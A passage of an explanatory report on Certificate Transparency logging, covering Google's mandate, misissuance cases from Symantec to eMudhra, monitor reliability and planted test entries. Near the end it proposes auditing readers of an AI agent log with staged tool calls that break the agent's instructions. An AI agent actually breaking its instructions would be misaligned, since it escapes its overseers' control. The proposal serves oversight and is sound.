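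An authority that breaks the new rule has to report the incident publicly and may be removed from the root store. The rule also covers certificates that are never presented to a browser, which the old arrangement did not. But it can't replace the browser's check, because someone has to find an unlogged certificate before Google can act on it, whereas a browser checks every certificate it receives. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar would also not follow the rule.

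The new rule also would not have caught most of the faulty certificates of December 2025. Their authorities had submitted them to logs that Chrome recognised, and the policy requires only one such log. The certificates failed because browsers require more than one SCT, and because Apple and older versions of Chrome did not yet recognise the same logs. A similar mandate would work better if the legal duty matched the technical test, or if it at least required a report when the test fails.

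### One company's rule

The obvious objection is that Google imposed this system. Its engineers wrote the specification, its browser enforced it first, and its staff decided which objections counted. Chrome also required one SCT on each certificate to come from a log that Google ran, until Chrome 100 ended that requirement in 2022, according to Google's *Chrome Browser Update*. Google still chooses which logs and authorities Chrome recognises, at its "sole discretion". Firefox and Microsoft's Edge take their lists of logs from Google, so a mistake such as the 70-day timer affects all three browsers.

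Google's defenders can reply that it consulted widely and sometimes gave way. It postponed the general rule by six months. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, it later proposed limiting how long a root certificate may stay in Chrome's store to 7 years, then relaxed the limit to 15 after hearing from the authorities. In *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016), the authorities' own trade group, the PKI Consortium, applauded Chrome's decision to make logging compulsory and noted that authorities had spent more than two years supporting logging for EV certificates.

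This shows that Google listened, but not that anyone could have overruled it. For instance, nobody outside the company had a vote on hiding domain names. Apple's decision is better evidence that the rule had merit, because Apple competes with Google, keeps its own list of logs and set its own date.

The objection is fair as a complaint about accountability, but the record suggests that a process based more on consensus would not have produced the same result. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a shared forum. As late as December 2025, more than seven years after Chrome's deadline, those rules still did not require logging. Stark and colleagues also doubt that the system would have spread without investment from Google, Cloudflare and other large companies.

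### Conditions that made refusal work

Stark and colleagues credit the low error rate to three features of the system: a few companies could do the work for everyone, enforcement came in stages, and browser makers could adjust their policies. The wider history suggests six conditions to check before copying the scheme elsewhere, including for AI agents.

1. A few gatekeepers stood between the suppliers and the public. Chrome had more than two billion installations by the time of the 2018 rule, so a certificate that failed there was close to worthless for a public website. Google still took a risk by moving first, since frustrated users could switch to a browser that was less strict. Each browser maker that joined made switching less attractive and the rule harder to evade.

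2. The evidence travelled with the certificate, so a browser could judge it on the spot. Evidence that arrives separately is easier to get wrong. In mid-2017 a company with many websites sent SCTs from its own servers and used a log so new that many copies of Chrome did not recognise it. No visitors noticed, because Chrome did not yet require logging for those sites.

3. The check was cheap, automatic and took place just before the user relied on the certificate. In September 2018 Chrome needed 1.9 milliseconds on average to verify the SCTs for a connection, compared with 88 milliseconds for a full check of the certificate itself. It needed no human judgement, because the browser was only testing signatures and counting them. Firefox's long delay shows that even a simple check can take serious engineering.

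4. The suppliers were able to comply, and their customers had to do nothing. By the spring of 2018 virtually all public authorities had committed to logging by default, so most site owners got a compliant certificate with their next renewal. Pinning, by contrast, depended on each site owner configuring it correctly, and few tried.

5. The rule applied by date of issue. No working certificate failed overnight, and authorities could test their systems on new certificates while the old ones expired. This was possible because certificates have a limited life. For something with no expiry date, a rule that exempts whatever already exists could leave the exemption in place for good.

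6. Browser makers already had the power to remove suppliers. They had used it against DigiNotar in 2011, so an authority that resisted logging knew what it could lose. Google did not even need a complete list of its own. Chrome relied largely on the root stores of Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla until it launched its own programme in 2022, and in 2018 it simply added a further test for the authorities on those lists.

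## Judging what the logs caught

A public log can help in three ways when someone obtains a certificate they shouldn't have. It can alert people to a bad certificate that nobody has noticed (discovery), help investigators find others like it (measurement), and help browser makers justify and enforce a penalty against the certificate authority (sanction). A log that doesn't lead to discovery may still provide good evidence afterwards, so judging the logs fairly means assessing each use separately. The logs clearly led to discovery in three of the five cases below.

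| Case | Discovery | Measurement | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec's test certificates, 2015 | Google found one in the logs within four days | Partial, because most certificates were not yet logged | Compulsory logging for Symantec |
| Facebook's subdomains, 2016 | Facebook's own monitor found them | Not needed | None |
| WoSign's false dates, 2016 | GitHub complained to Google | The logs helped investigators see a pattern | Browsers refused new certificates |
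| CrossCert, 2017 | An outsider found certificates in the logs after about six months | Partial, because records of the underlying checks were incomplete | Browser makers phased out Symantec |
| The .gh, .sl and .as hijacks, 2026 | Google has not said | Google and journalists found more victims in the logs | None, since Google found no fault with the authorities |

### Symantec's test certificates

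At about 19:20 GMT on 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it through the logs. They don't give the date of the discovery, but it took at most four days. The precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, so Chrome's first logging rule covered it. It was valid for one day and had expired before the announcement.

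Symantec's staff had made it while testing a product. The company said its testing tool had destroyed the private keys, and Google had no reason to think users were at risk. The case matters mainly because of what happened when Symantec tried to find out how often its staff had done this.

Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes an "exhaustive" review of more than 100,000 test certificates going back to 1995. The review found 23 that Symantec should not have issued: six for Google, seven for the browser maker Opera, and ten for three unnamed organisations. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reports that Google then found several more questionable certificates using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Google shared them with other root store operators on 6 October, and Symantec reopened its investigation two days later. On 12 October,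 Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domain owners, and thousands for unregistered domains.

The number for unregistered domains fell from 3,073 to 2,548 within a day. Sleevi gives it as 2,458, probably by swapping two digits. *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (Wilson, 2015) opened a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, where Rob Stradling of the rival authority Comodo counted 187 rows in the list for registered domains, three of them duplicates. Since 187 is 23 plus 164, the list probably included the certificates from the first review.

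Stradling also looked up the serial numbers in the logs and found only a few of them. Old records from Comodo's web crawler showed two more of the listed certificates in use on live websites, although Symantec had said that the test certificates never left its laboratory. Symantec replied that those two were properly issued. Its list was therefore not an accurate count of violations. Outsiders could not have produced a better list from the logs, because most authorities that supported logging at the time logged only their Extended Validation certificates.

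According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, the practice went on from April 2009 to September 2015. Internal controls and outside audits failed to stop it, and a single log entry exposed it. Sleevi argued that logging the other kinds of certificate would have given a much better picture of the problem and might have revealed it sooner. Besides imposing the logging rule of June 2016, Google asked why Symantec's review had missed what Google found, and demanded an outside security audit that would check, among other things, that nobody could easily tamper with Symantec's internal logs. Symantec dismissed three employees and conceded that logging works for detection when domain owners monitor the logs.

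### A certificate one team had not heard of

Facebook built its own monitor and described an early find in April 2016. Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for several subdomains of fb.com that Facebook's security team did not recognise. A hosting vendor had requested them for some small websites, with permission from another team at Facebook. The company had the certificates revoked within hours.

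The alert worked, but there was no attack for it to stop. It also depended on Let's Encrypt's voluntary decision to log all its certificates before browsers required it to. The incident complicates the idea that a domain's owner knows which certificates are genuine. In a large company, the person who reads the alert may not know what a colleague has ordered, and has to find out before deciding whether to revoke anything.

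### WoSign's false dates

Industry rules barred certificate authorities from signing new certificates with the outdated hash function SHA-1 after 2015. Browsers planned to enforce the ban by checking each certificate's issue date. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, kept signing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 but dated them December 2015.

This case began with a report from GitHub, a company that hosts software code, and not with the logs. On 17 August 2016 GitHub told Google that WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Mozilla opened a public discussion of WoSign's conduct a week later, by which time the backdating had been going on for months. The logs did help investigators examine many of WoSign's certificates together, and a suspicious number of the SHA-1 certificates were dated Sunday, 20 December 2015.

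The logs also helped enforce the penalty. Google and Mozilla decided to reject WoSign certificates dated after 21 October 2016, which meant relying on dates written by an authority that had just been caught falsifying them. Apple instead accepted existing certificates from one of WoSign's intermediates only if they had appeared in public logs by 19 September, since WoSign could not backdate entries in logs run by others.

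Chrome can now apply a similar test to any authority. In 2024, Google banned new certificates from GlobalTrust, an Austrian authority, but older ones continued to work. Chrome used the dates in the SCTs to decide which certificates were new, according to Risky Biz News' *Google throws out GlobalTrust certs*. To get round such a ban by backdating certificates, an authority would also need a log operator to falsify its timestamps.

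### CrossCert and the end of Symantec

Symantec allowed four partner companies to check applicants and issue certificates in its name. On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer told Mozilla's mailing list about suspicious Symantec certificates he had found in the logs, including some for example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. A Korean partner, CrossCert, was responsible. The example.com certificates dated from July 2016, soon after Google's logging rule for Symantec took effect. The rule had made them public, but nobody reported them for about six months.

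The investigation confirmed 127 misissued certificates. Some contained domains that neither company controlled, and others had typing errors or "test" as the name of the organisation. Mozilla found that some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuance system. The system recorded the overrides, but Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the records. Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise its partners, and it did not notice until 2017 that CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money.

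Ars Technica reported in March 2017 that Symantec had allegedly misissued more than 30,000 certificates. That figure is an estimate of how many certificates were in doubt. CrossCert had issued over 10,000 certificates and Symantec's other partners over 20,000, and Symantec promised to recheck all of CrossCert's and any of the others with deficient validation. For some of CrossCert's certificates, the records of telephone checks were incomplete, so nobody could confirm that the checks had taken place. The Certificate Transparency logs couldn't resolve this, because they show that a certificate exists and don't record the calls made to validate it.

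Google proposed to stop recognising Symantec's Extended Validation status at once and to phase out its existing certificates. Symantec objected strongly, as TuneTheWeb's *Thoughts on Google versus Symantec* recounts, and told Mozilla that revoking every certificate from its partners would be disproportionate. That argument was reasonable if only the 127 certificates were considered. But Mozilla's list of Symantec's failings also includes missing audits, partners that Symantec barely supervised, and a customer that kept issuing certificates after Symantec had told it to stop. Much of that evidence came from audit reports and Symantec's own disclosures. The case began with evidence from the logs, but that evidence alone could not have justified removing Symantec.

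According to Ars Technica, Symantec accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015, so removing it was far more disruptive than removing DigiNotar. The browser makers eventually agreed on a gradual schedule. Mozilla planned to start rejecting Symantec certificates in May 2018 if they were issued before 1 June 2016, when Google's logging rule took effect. It planned to start rejecting the rest, with some exceptions, in October 2018. Backdating certificates would not have helped Symantec, since older ones stopped working sooner.

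### Three hijacked country domains in 2026

In September 2026 attackers compromised the country-code domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). They changed the DNS records of Google domains and others, which let them pass the certificate authorities' domain checks. Google saw no reason to think the authorities had done anything wrong.

The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found 12 unauthorised certificates for Google and YouTube names in the logs. Let's Encrypt had issued 11 of them, and an authority called ZeroSSL had issued the other. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, a report by a German newsletter, gives the same seven domains and the same dates from its own search. The Hacker News' table lists when each certificate first appeared in a log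 and when it was revoked, which allows a calculation of how long each remained valid after becoming public:

| Certificates | First logged | Revoked | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for .gh names | 22 September, 11:03 and 11:59 | 26 September, 02:41 | About 3 days 15 hours |
| One for a .sl name, from ZeroSSL | 25 September, 04:51 | 26 September, 14:56 | 34 hours |
| Five for .sl names, from Let's Encrypt | 25 September, 04:36 to 06:07 | 1 October, 19:36 | 6 days 13 hours to 6 days 15 hours |
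| Four for .as names | 27 September, 03:33 to 04:37 | 1 October, 19:18 | About 4 days 15 hours |

The median is about 4 days and 16 hours. Some users may have been protected sooner, because Chrome also blocked the certificates through its own emergency list, but Google has not said when it did so.

Google's account, *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), supports the claim that the logs helped measure the damage, but leaves unclear whether they also gave the first warning. Published on 6 October, it states only that the company "became aware" of the hijacks the previous week. It first mentions the logs after describing how Google blocked the certificates for its own names and worked with the authorities to revoke them. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, gives the same order of events, writing that the logs "subsequently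 revealed" other victims, including leading global brands.

The dates make the question harder, because certificate authorities revoked three of the certificates on Saturday 26 September, before the week in which Google says it learned of the hijacks. Perhaps someone else reported those three, or Google's wording is loose. Either way, the early revocations did not lead to a quick clean-up. The five .sl certificates from Let's Encrypt had been public since 25 September but stayed valid until 1 October. The attackers also obtained their first .as certificate about a day after Let's Encrypt revoked the two for .gh.

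A simple monitor could have caught most of this. In the records that The Hacker News reviewed, which go back to at least 10 September, all the other certificates for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own certificate authority. A program that flagged any other issuer would have raised an alert on the first day for each of those domains. Google now advises companies to monitor all their domains, including regional and unused ones.

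The full number of certificates is uncertain. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a count of 32 by the news site iTnews, which compared the logs with Google's list of certificates blocked in Chrome. Most of the certificates in each wave were issued within about 90 minutes. Nobody has independently reproduced the count, and it would leave out any victim missing from Google's list. Google said publicly that it "cannot guarantee that our analysis identified every affected domain" (quoted in Markovic (2026), *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains*).

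The slowest response in 2026 was much faster than the 50 days it took to revoke DigiNotar's false Google certificate. It is less clear that responses have become faster since logging began. In November 2017, after trouble at the registry for Togo's .tg domain, Cater (2017) noted in *.tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* that Mozilla had already blocked a google.tg certificate issued three days earlier. One case can't establish a trend, but this one gives no sign that nine more years of practice made responses faster.

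A few days is also a long time for an attacker who only needs to collect passwords. *Hackers hijack .gh registries* (2026), a reprint of an article from The Hacker News, notes that Google did not say whether anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its sites. The logs cannot show whether anyone did, since they record when an authority issued a certificate but not who later received it from a web server.

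Revocation may not end the danger either. The industry's rules allow an authority to reuse a completed check of a domain for up to 200 days, and Let's Encrypt does so for 30. An attacker who passed the check during a hijack might therefore get another certificate after the owner has regained control. At that point, owners can block this by publishing a DNS record that restricts who may issue certificates for the domain, as Google recommends.

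### Abuse deterred and abuse missed

These cases don't show how many attacks the logs prevented, because an attacker who decides against requesting a false certificate that would become public leaves nothing to count. Some attackers evidently aren't deterred. Those behind the 2026 hijacks obtained logged certificates for some of the best-known names on the web, perhaps because they expected to finish before anyone acted. Others may have switched to methods that don't need a false certificate, which would reduce misissuance without making users much safer.

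No one can count the abuse that went unnoticed, either. The chance of discovery depends heavily on whether a program can recognise the fault from the log entry. Ristić's *Four CA stories* describes how a configuration change at Let's Encrypt produced 645 certificates that did not properly match their precertificates. Ayer discovered the problem within minutes, as his software could detect the mismatch without knowing what the customers had ordered. A certificate obtained through a hijack has no such flaw and can look exactly like one the owner requested. Even a company that runs logs can miss false certificates for its own addresses, as Cloudflare did when an authority issued twelve for 1.1.1.1 over 18 months.

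Researchers have tried to find such attacks years later. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* combines four years of certificate logs with historical DNS data and internet scans to identify domains that attackers probably hijacked to steal login details. Combining these sources helps because an unexpected certificate is much more suspicious if the domain's traffic briefly went to an unfamiliar server at about the same time. The method looks for a known pattern of attack, so it cannot count everything that the logs' readers missed.

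The number of known cases is a poor measure of whether logging works. Symantec's count rose from one to thousands within a month, mostly because people looked harder at certificates that already existed. A year with few reported cases might mean that authorities had become more careful, or that fewer people were reading the logs.

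## Getting the logs read

A browser can refuse a certificate that lacks proof of logging, but it can't check whether anyone has read the log, because reading happens after the certificate is issued and doesn't change the certificate. Browser makers could hardly penalise site owners for failing to read the logs, because their main sanction is to block the site, which would hurt the visitors they want to protect.

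The designers counted on self-interest instead, since a bank has good reason to look for false certificates in its own name. Sun, Lin and colleagues point out in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that an owner who reads the logs directly has every incentive to do it well, but most owners rely on a monitor that someone else runs. Outsiders can use proofs to check a log, but they have no equivalent proofs to show that a monitor has overlooked an entry or reported it a month late.

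### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to find websites. A device has to reach the service before it can look up any name, so the service's certificate covers the numerical address itself. From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina CA, the Croatian authority that Microsoft trusted but the other big software makers did not, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, and all twelve went into the public logs.

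Fina told Cloudflare that its staff had been testing the live issuing system and had entered the wrong address. The certificates hardly looked genuine, since most of their domain names were unregistered and at least one named a fictitious company, TEST D.D., as its holder. Fina also said that the private keys had stayed in its own systems until it destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before any outsider complained, five of them within 33 minutes, so somebody there evidently knew about them, yet the company kept issuing more.

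Cloudflare should have noticed, because it operates logs and also runs a monitor that alerts its customers to new certificates. It blames three failures of its own. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, staff could not have kept up by hand with the huge number of certificates in Cloudflare's name, and the company had not set up enough filtering. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had also left them off for some of its domains.

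Outsiders spotted the certificates first:

| Time in September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st, 05:23 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2nd, 04:50 | A report reaches Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, where staff misjudge it |
| 3rd, 02:35 | The same happens to a second report |
| 3rd, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report on a public mailing list |
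| 3rd, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina and Microsoft |
| 3rd, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4th, 06:13 to 06:33 | Fina revokes the last three |

The first report came 561 days after Fina issued the first certificate. The news then took about 54 hours to reach the right people at Cloudflare, and Fina revoked the remaining certificates less than 20 hours after that.

DigiNotar's rogue certificates were discovered in 49 days without public logs, but only because someone was using one in an attack. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used Fina's certificates, so there were probably no victims to report them. Cloudflare still calls their detection lucky, because most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged and Fina could have issued them without logging them.

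Once people started looking, they found more of Fina's errors within a day or so. In *Incident Report*, Zhang (2025) told Mozilla's security mailing list on 3 September about the three certificates that were still valid. Other contributors soon added a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and three for addresses that exist only inside private networks. Some of Fina's certificates had spaces in their domain names. A contributor named Wayne found most of these by searching Censys, one of the monitors, and said that a complete list of Fina's errors would take a while.

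A root store's operator could run a program that checks the certificates of every authority it trusts for faults like these. After the Fina case, the blog Unmitigated Risk argued for monitoring that leads directly to corrective action, and for limits on the damage a small authority can do. Microsoft was the obvious candidate to read the logs because it had trusted Fina, which its competitors left out of their root stores.

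### Testing the monitors

Owners who don't want to depend on a monitor can read the logs themselves, but there is a lot to read. Li, Lin and colleagues, in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, examined 88 logs that held 2.87 billion entries in October 2018. They estimated that even the smallest adequate set of logs grew by about 5 million entries, or 28 GB, a day. Sun and colleagues put the total at about 6 million new entries a day in 2018 and 15 million in 2022.

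In a study first published in 2019, Li and colleagues tested five monitors with a public search: crt.sh, SSLMate, Censys, and those run by Google and Facebook. They searched for the certificates of 6,000 websites, the 1,000 most popular and 5,000 picked at random from the top million. The data covered 3,000,431 certificates. No monitor returned the full set for every domain. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, the results omitted between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. For some domains, even the combined results of all five monitors were probably incomplete.

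Kimura (2023), in *Reliability of Monitors*, asked a mailing list on logging policy whether anyone had a remedy for this. Andrew Ayer, who founded SSLMate, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. Ayer had exchanged emails with one of the researchers in May 2019 and had found several mistakes in the test. The researchers' program read only the first page of multi-page results, and it used an experimental address that SSLMate had never documented. Some of the "missing" certificates came from authorities that browsers don't trust. Many others were precertificates, which SSLMate leaves out on purpose because it returns the matching final certificate. Ayer said the researchers could not produce any properly logged certificate that SSLMate had missed.

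Ayer sells the service he was defending, but his objections are specific, and he offered to release emails that would also contradict the paper's statement that SSLMate never sent its findings. The objections are convincing enough to make the headline percentages a poor guide to how many certificates owners can't see, but they don't answer the findings about the other four monitors. One complaint about SSLMate is still partly valid. A search for zendesk.com, which has a very large number of certificates, ended in an error. Ayer answered that customers can pay for a dedicated index, but an owner who hasn't paid still doesn't get the list. If researchers could mistake the first page of results for the full list, a busy administrator could too.

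Several of the same researchers worked with Sun on a program called a watcher, which tests monitors continuously. It sends every monitor the same search at once, combines the results into a reference list, and checks each monitor's results against that list for missing certificates. It sets aside omissions explained by a monitor's known limits, such as a cap on the number of results. Machine learning then helps the researchers find what the remaining missing certificates have in common.

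The trial ran for 52 days, from 25 January to 16 March 2020, on 4,000 randomly chosen domains. It covered the five monitors from the earlier study and a sixth, run by the certificate authority Entrust. The trial and follow-up experiments involved 8.26 million certificates and revealed 14 potential flaws in the monitors' design or software.

At least one of the flaws would have been easy to exploit. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although domain names are not. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", and a search for "www.facebook.com" would not have found it.

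The monitors could also be slow. None published its longest delay, so Sun and colleagues estimated it from the trial: two days for Google and SSLMate, three for Facebook, six for crt.sh, 15 for Censys and 34 for Entrust. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was in mass use for 25 days, so an owner who relied on Entrust's search might not have found such a certificate until the attack was over.

The watcher also has a serious weakness. It relies entirely on what the monitors return, and it treats a certificate returned by only one or two of them as irrelevant unless the certificate is very new or short-lived. With six monitors, it would discard a false certificate that four had missed, which is the kind an owner should worry about most.

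It may also report some omissions that aren't real. It pairs a precertificate with its final certificate by comparing the issuer's name and other details. Ayer criticised the earlier study for doing this, because some authorities sign precertificates with a separate certificate, which makes the names differ. The 14 flaws are therefore better read as a list of things that can go wrong than as a measure of how often they do.

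The data are also more than six years old, and the researchers reported the flaws to the monitors' operators, who may have fixed them. Both studies tested only searches, but many owners never search and depend on automatic alerts.

### Too many alerts

An alert can arrive on time and still go unread. *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* (Yang and Nakarikanti) describes how this happened to Cloudflare's customers. Since 2019, the company had offered to email customers whenever a new certificate for their domain appeared in a log. By September 2026, the service covered more than 650,000 domains. Most of the emails were about certificates that Cloudflare had obtained for the customer, some of which renew every 60 days. One customer who switched the service off on all their sites said, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

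If each of 650,000 domains had one certificate renewed six times a year, the renewals would generate almost four million routine emails. That number would keep growing because the industry has voted to limit certificate lifetimes to 47 days by 2029.

Cloudflare ordered these certificates, so in principle it could tell which alerts to suppress. But one system placed the orders and another read the logs, and the two could not reliably match their records of a certificate. The log-reading system already computed a fingerprint of each certificate's contents, which is the same for the precertificate and the final certificate. The ordering system received only the final certificate, so it couldn't compute the fingerprint until that arrived. By then the precertificate was in the log and Cloudflare had already emailed the customer about it.

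Cloudflare solved this by matching on the public key. It generates a new key pair for every order and now records a hash of the public key at that point, before anything reaches a log. When an entry appears, the log-reading system hashes the public key in it and looks for that hash among the recorded orders. If it finds a match, it sends no email. Certificates that customers obtain elsewhere and upload still trigger an email, because Cloudflare did not create their keys.

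This filter is fairly safe. An outsider can't use a certificate with one of Cloudflare's public keys without the matching private key, so suppressing the alert does little to help an attacker. The remaining weak point is the record of orders, because anyone able to add a hash to it could silence the alert for their own certificate.

The filter works because the company that reads the log also ordered the certificates. Facebook's security team had no list of the company's orders when it came across the fb.com certificates in 2016. Many large companies probably lack one too, because they buy certificates from several suppliers through several departments. To get useful alerts, they first need a complete record of their orders, made as each order is placed.

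Flagging certificates from unfamiliar authorities doesn't require such a record, and it would have exposed most of the 2026 domain hijacks. But it fails when the attacker gets a certificate from the owner's usual authority.

### Keys that anyone could work out

Domain owners check the logs for domain names but rarely examine the certificate authorities' cryptographic keys. A case that came to light in October 2026 showed how long a fault in those keys could last. In April 2025, the Indian authority eMudhra created eight intermediate certificates, six for signing website certificates and two for signing software. In May, Sectigo, another authority, also signed all eight.

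The private key for such a certificate is a number. To get the public key, the authority starts from a fixed point on a curve and adds it to itself that many times, using a special kind of arithmetic. Working back from the public key to the private key is impractical if the authority picks the number at random from about 10^115 possibilities. eMudhra's eight private keys were all between 4 and 237.

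Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys from the public certificates by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each key takes at most 255 steps, and Helme's laptop finished them all in under a second. Anyone who had done the same could have signed a false certificate for any website. The certificates pass every structural test, so the only way to find the fault is to try small numbers.

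Helme counts 17 months during which the evidence was public, while eMudhra says 18, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). The keys were created in April 2025 and the discovery came on 17 October 2026, so the gap was between 17 and a half and 18 and a half months, depending on the day in April. eMudhra passed two independent audits during that time.

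The researcher who found the keys goes by Wayne, the same name as the contributor who had searched for Fina's faulty certificates a year earlier. *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) reports that the work took an afternoon. As proof, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the results to the operators of the root stores. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public page about the incident, Chrome and Firefox had blocks in place the same day, Apple's devices on the 19th and Microsoft's platforms on the 20th. On the 22nd, eMudhra announced that it was leaving the website certificate business, which brought in only 1% of its revenue. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* later reported that eight more of the company's CAs had been revoked.

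A possible early clue came in June 2025, when Sectigo reported that eMudhra had signed the revocation lists of six intermediates with the wrong keys (Mozilla, 2025). Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public record of the 2026 compromise, lists the earlier incident as related but does not establish that the same six intermediates were involved in both. If they were, someone outside the company had tested signatures against the weak public keys within weeks of the keys' creation, but had no reason to test the keys themselves.

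The unread evidence in this case was in the intermediates' own certificates, not in any log entry for a website. Checking the logs afterwards turned up no website certificate from any of the eight intermediates, so browsers that require logging would have rejected a forged one. Many programs never check for logging and had no such protection.

Searching public keys for weaknesses is feasible on a large scale. Schneier on Security's *Factoring RSA Keys with Many Zeros* (2026) describes how badkeys, an open-source project, gathered keys from certificate logs, internet scans and other public sources. Some of the weak keys were in logged certificates belonging to large organisations. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) traced another group of weak keys to a fault in a file transfer program and recovered 677 private keys from scans. A root store operator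 could run tests like these on every intermediate certificate before accepting it, with almost no effort.

### Who pays for the reading

A monitor has to go through every log entry to find the few that matter, so one that watches a single domain downloads nearly as much as one that watches a million. This favours a small number of large services. Sun and colleagues listed twelve in 2024. Ten were running, and Google had suspended its own. Only five of the ten let the public search for certificates, while the others just sent alerts to subscribers. The number today is uncertain, because MerkleMap is not on the list and some of the ten may have closed since.

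Fewer than ten monitors were independent of the system they watched. Certificate authorities ran three monitors: Sectigo has crt.sh, and Entrust and DigiCert had their own. Cloudflare, which also runs logs, had a fourth. An authority has little incentive to look for its own mistakes, but it may be keen to find a competitor's, as Rob Stradling of Comodo was with Symantec's.

Most of the money for monitoring the logs comes from companies with some other reason to be involved. Cloudflare includes alerts in every plan, even the free ones, and Sectigo lets anyone use crt.sh. Cloudflare had its own monitor, but its staff relied on crt.sh to investigate the 1.1.1.1 certificates. SSLMate charges for its most demanding searches. The people who reported Fina and eMudhra had no duty to check the logs.

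A free service can be very good, but its users have little recourse if it misses something. Matt Palmer argued in reply to Kimura that customers have grounds to complain about missing certificates only if the monitor's contract promises a complete set. Few small site owners are likely to negotiate such a contract.

When a site misses a misissued certificate, the harm also falls largely on other people. An impostor can steal the password of a visitor who didn't choose the site's monitor and probably doesn't know whether it has one. That is a reason for a logging mandate to fund reading as well as logging, and to name someone who must do the reading. Voluntary reading has worked best for well-known domains and for faults that interest researchers.

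### Planting a false entry

A direct way to test a log's readers is to add a suspicious entry without telling them and time their response. A company can do this with certificates without breaking any rules. A manager outside the security team requests a real certificate for one of the company's domains from an authority the company doesn't normally use. The request is genuine, so the certificate isn't misissued, but it should look exactly like a misissued one to the security team. The manager keeps the private key safe and has the certificate revoked when the test ends.

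Each stage needs its own timing, because a delay can arise at any of them. In the 1.1.1.1 case, nearly all of it came before anyone had noticed:

| Stage | Time taken for 1.1.1.1 |
|---|---|
| From the first certificate to the first public report | 561 days |
| From that report to the right team | About 54 hours |
| From the team to a complaint to the authority | 77 minutes |
| From the complaint to the last revocation | About 18 hours |

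The planted entries should include simple cases and awkward ones, such as IP addresses and little-used regional domains. Some should arrive at weekends. The issuing authority and the type of certificate should also vary, or the readers may learn to recognise the tests.

Catching one planted entry is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that misses one suspicious entry in ten would still catch all of five planted entries 59% of the time, but all of 30 only about 4% of the time. A regulator who wants reasonable confidence that the miss rate is below 10% therefore needs to see the monitor catch about 30 planted entries in a row. The regulator could also test the readers of an agent log with staged tool calls that break the agent's instructions, and the same arithmetic would apply. The time allowed for a response should depend on how quickly an attacker, or an agent, could do harm.

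## Keeping log operators honest and available

A monitor can report only what the log operator shows it. If the operator loses an entry, falls behind or hides a certificate on purpose, even a diligent reader will miss it. Most of the known trouble has come from breakdowns. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025 and classes 16 of them as fatal to the log:

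| Failure | Cases | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log signed an SCT but never added the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 |
| An outage lasted several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed a tree head that didn't match its contents or an earlier tree head | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry contradicted itself | 1 | 1 |
| An intruder may have taken the signing key | 1 | 1 |

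Ayer traces most of these failures to engineering problems, mainly unsuitable databases and software that signed SCTs before it had added the certificates. Cosmic rays probably caused two, and a break-in caused one. Ayer attributes none to a dishonest operator, but four have no confirmed cause, and an operator who had hidden a certificate would probably blame a bug.

### Google misses its own deadline

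Google's Aviator log normally added a certificate about an hour and a half after accepting it. On 16 October 2016 the delay reached 26.2 hours, exceeding the log's promised maximum of 24. *Google Aviator incident under investigation* (Hadfield, 2016) includes an explanation from the team that ran the log. Some high-volume users had submitted a large backlog over six hours, without meaning any harm, and the log's protection against flooding did not activate when it should have. The ranges of late entries listed in the report total 182,548 entries. All of them eventually appeared, so a false certificate among them would have stayed hidden for at most 2.2 hours longer than the rules allowed.

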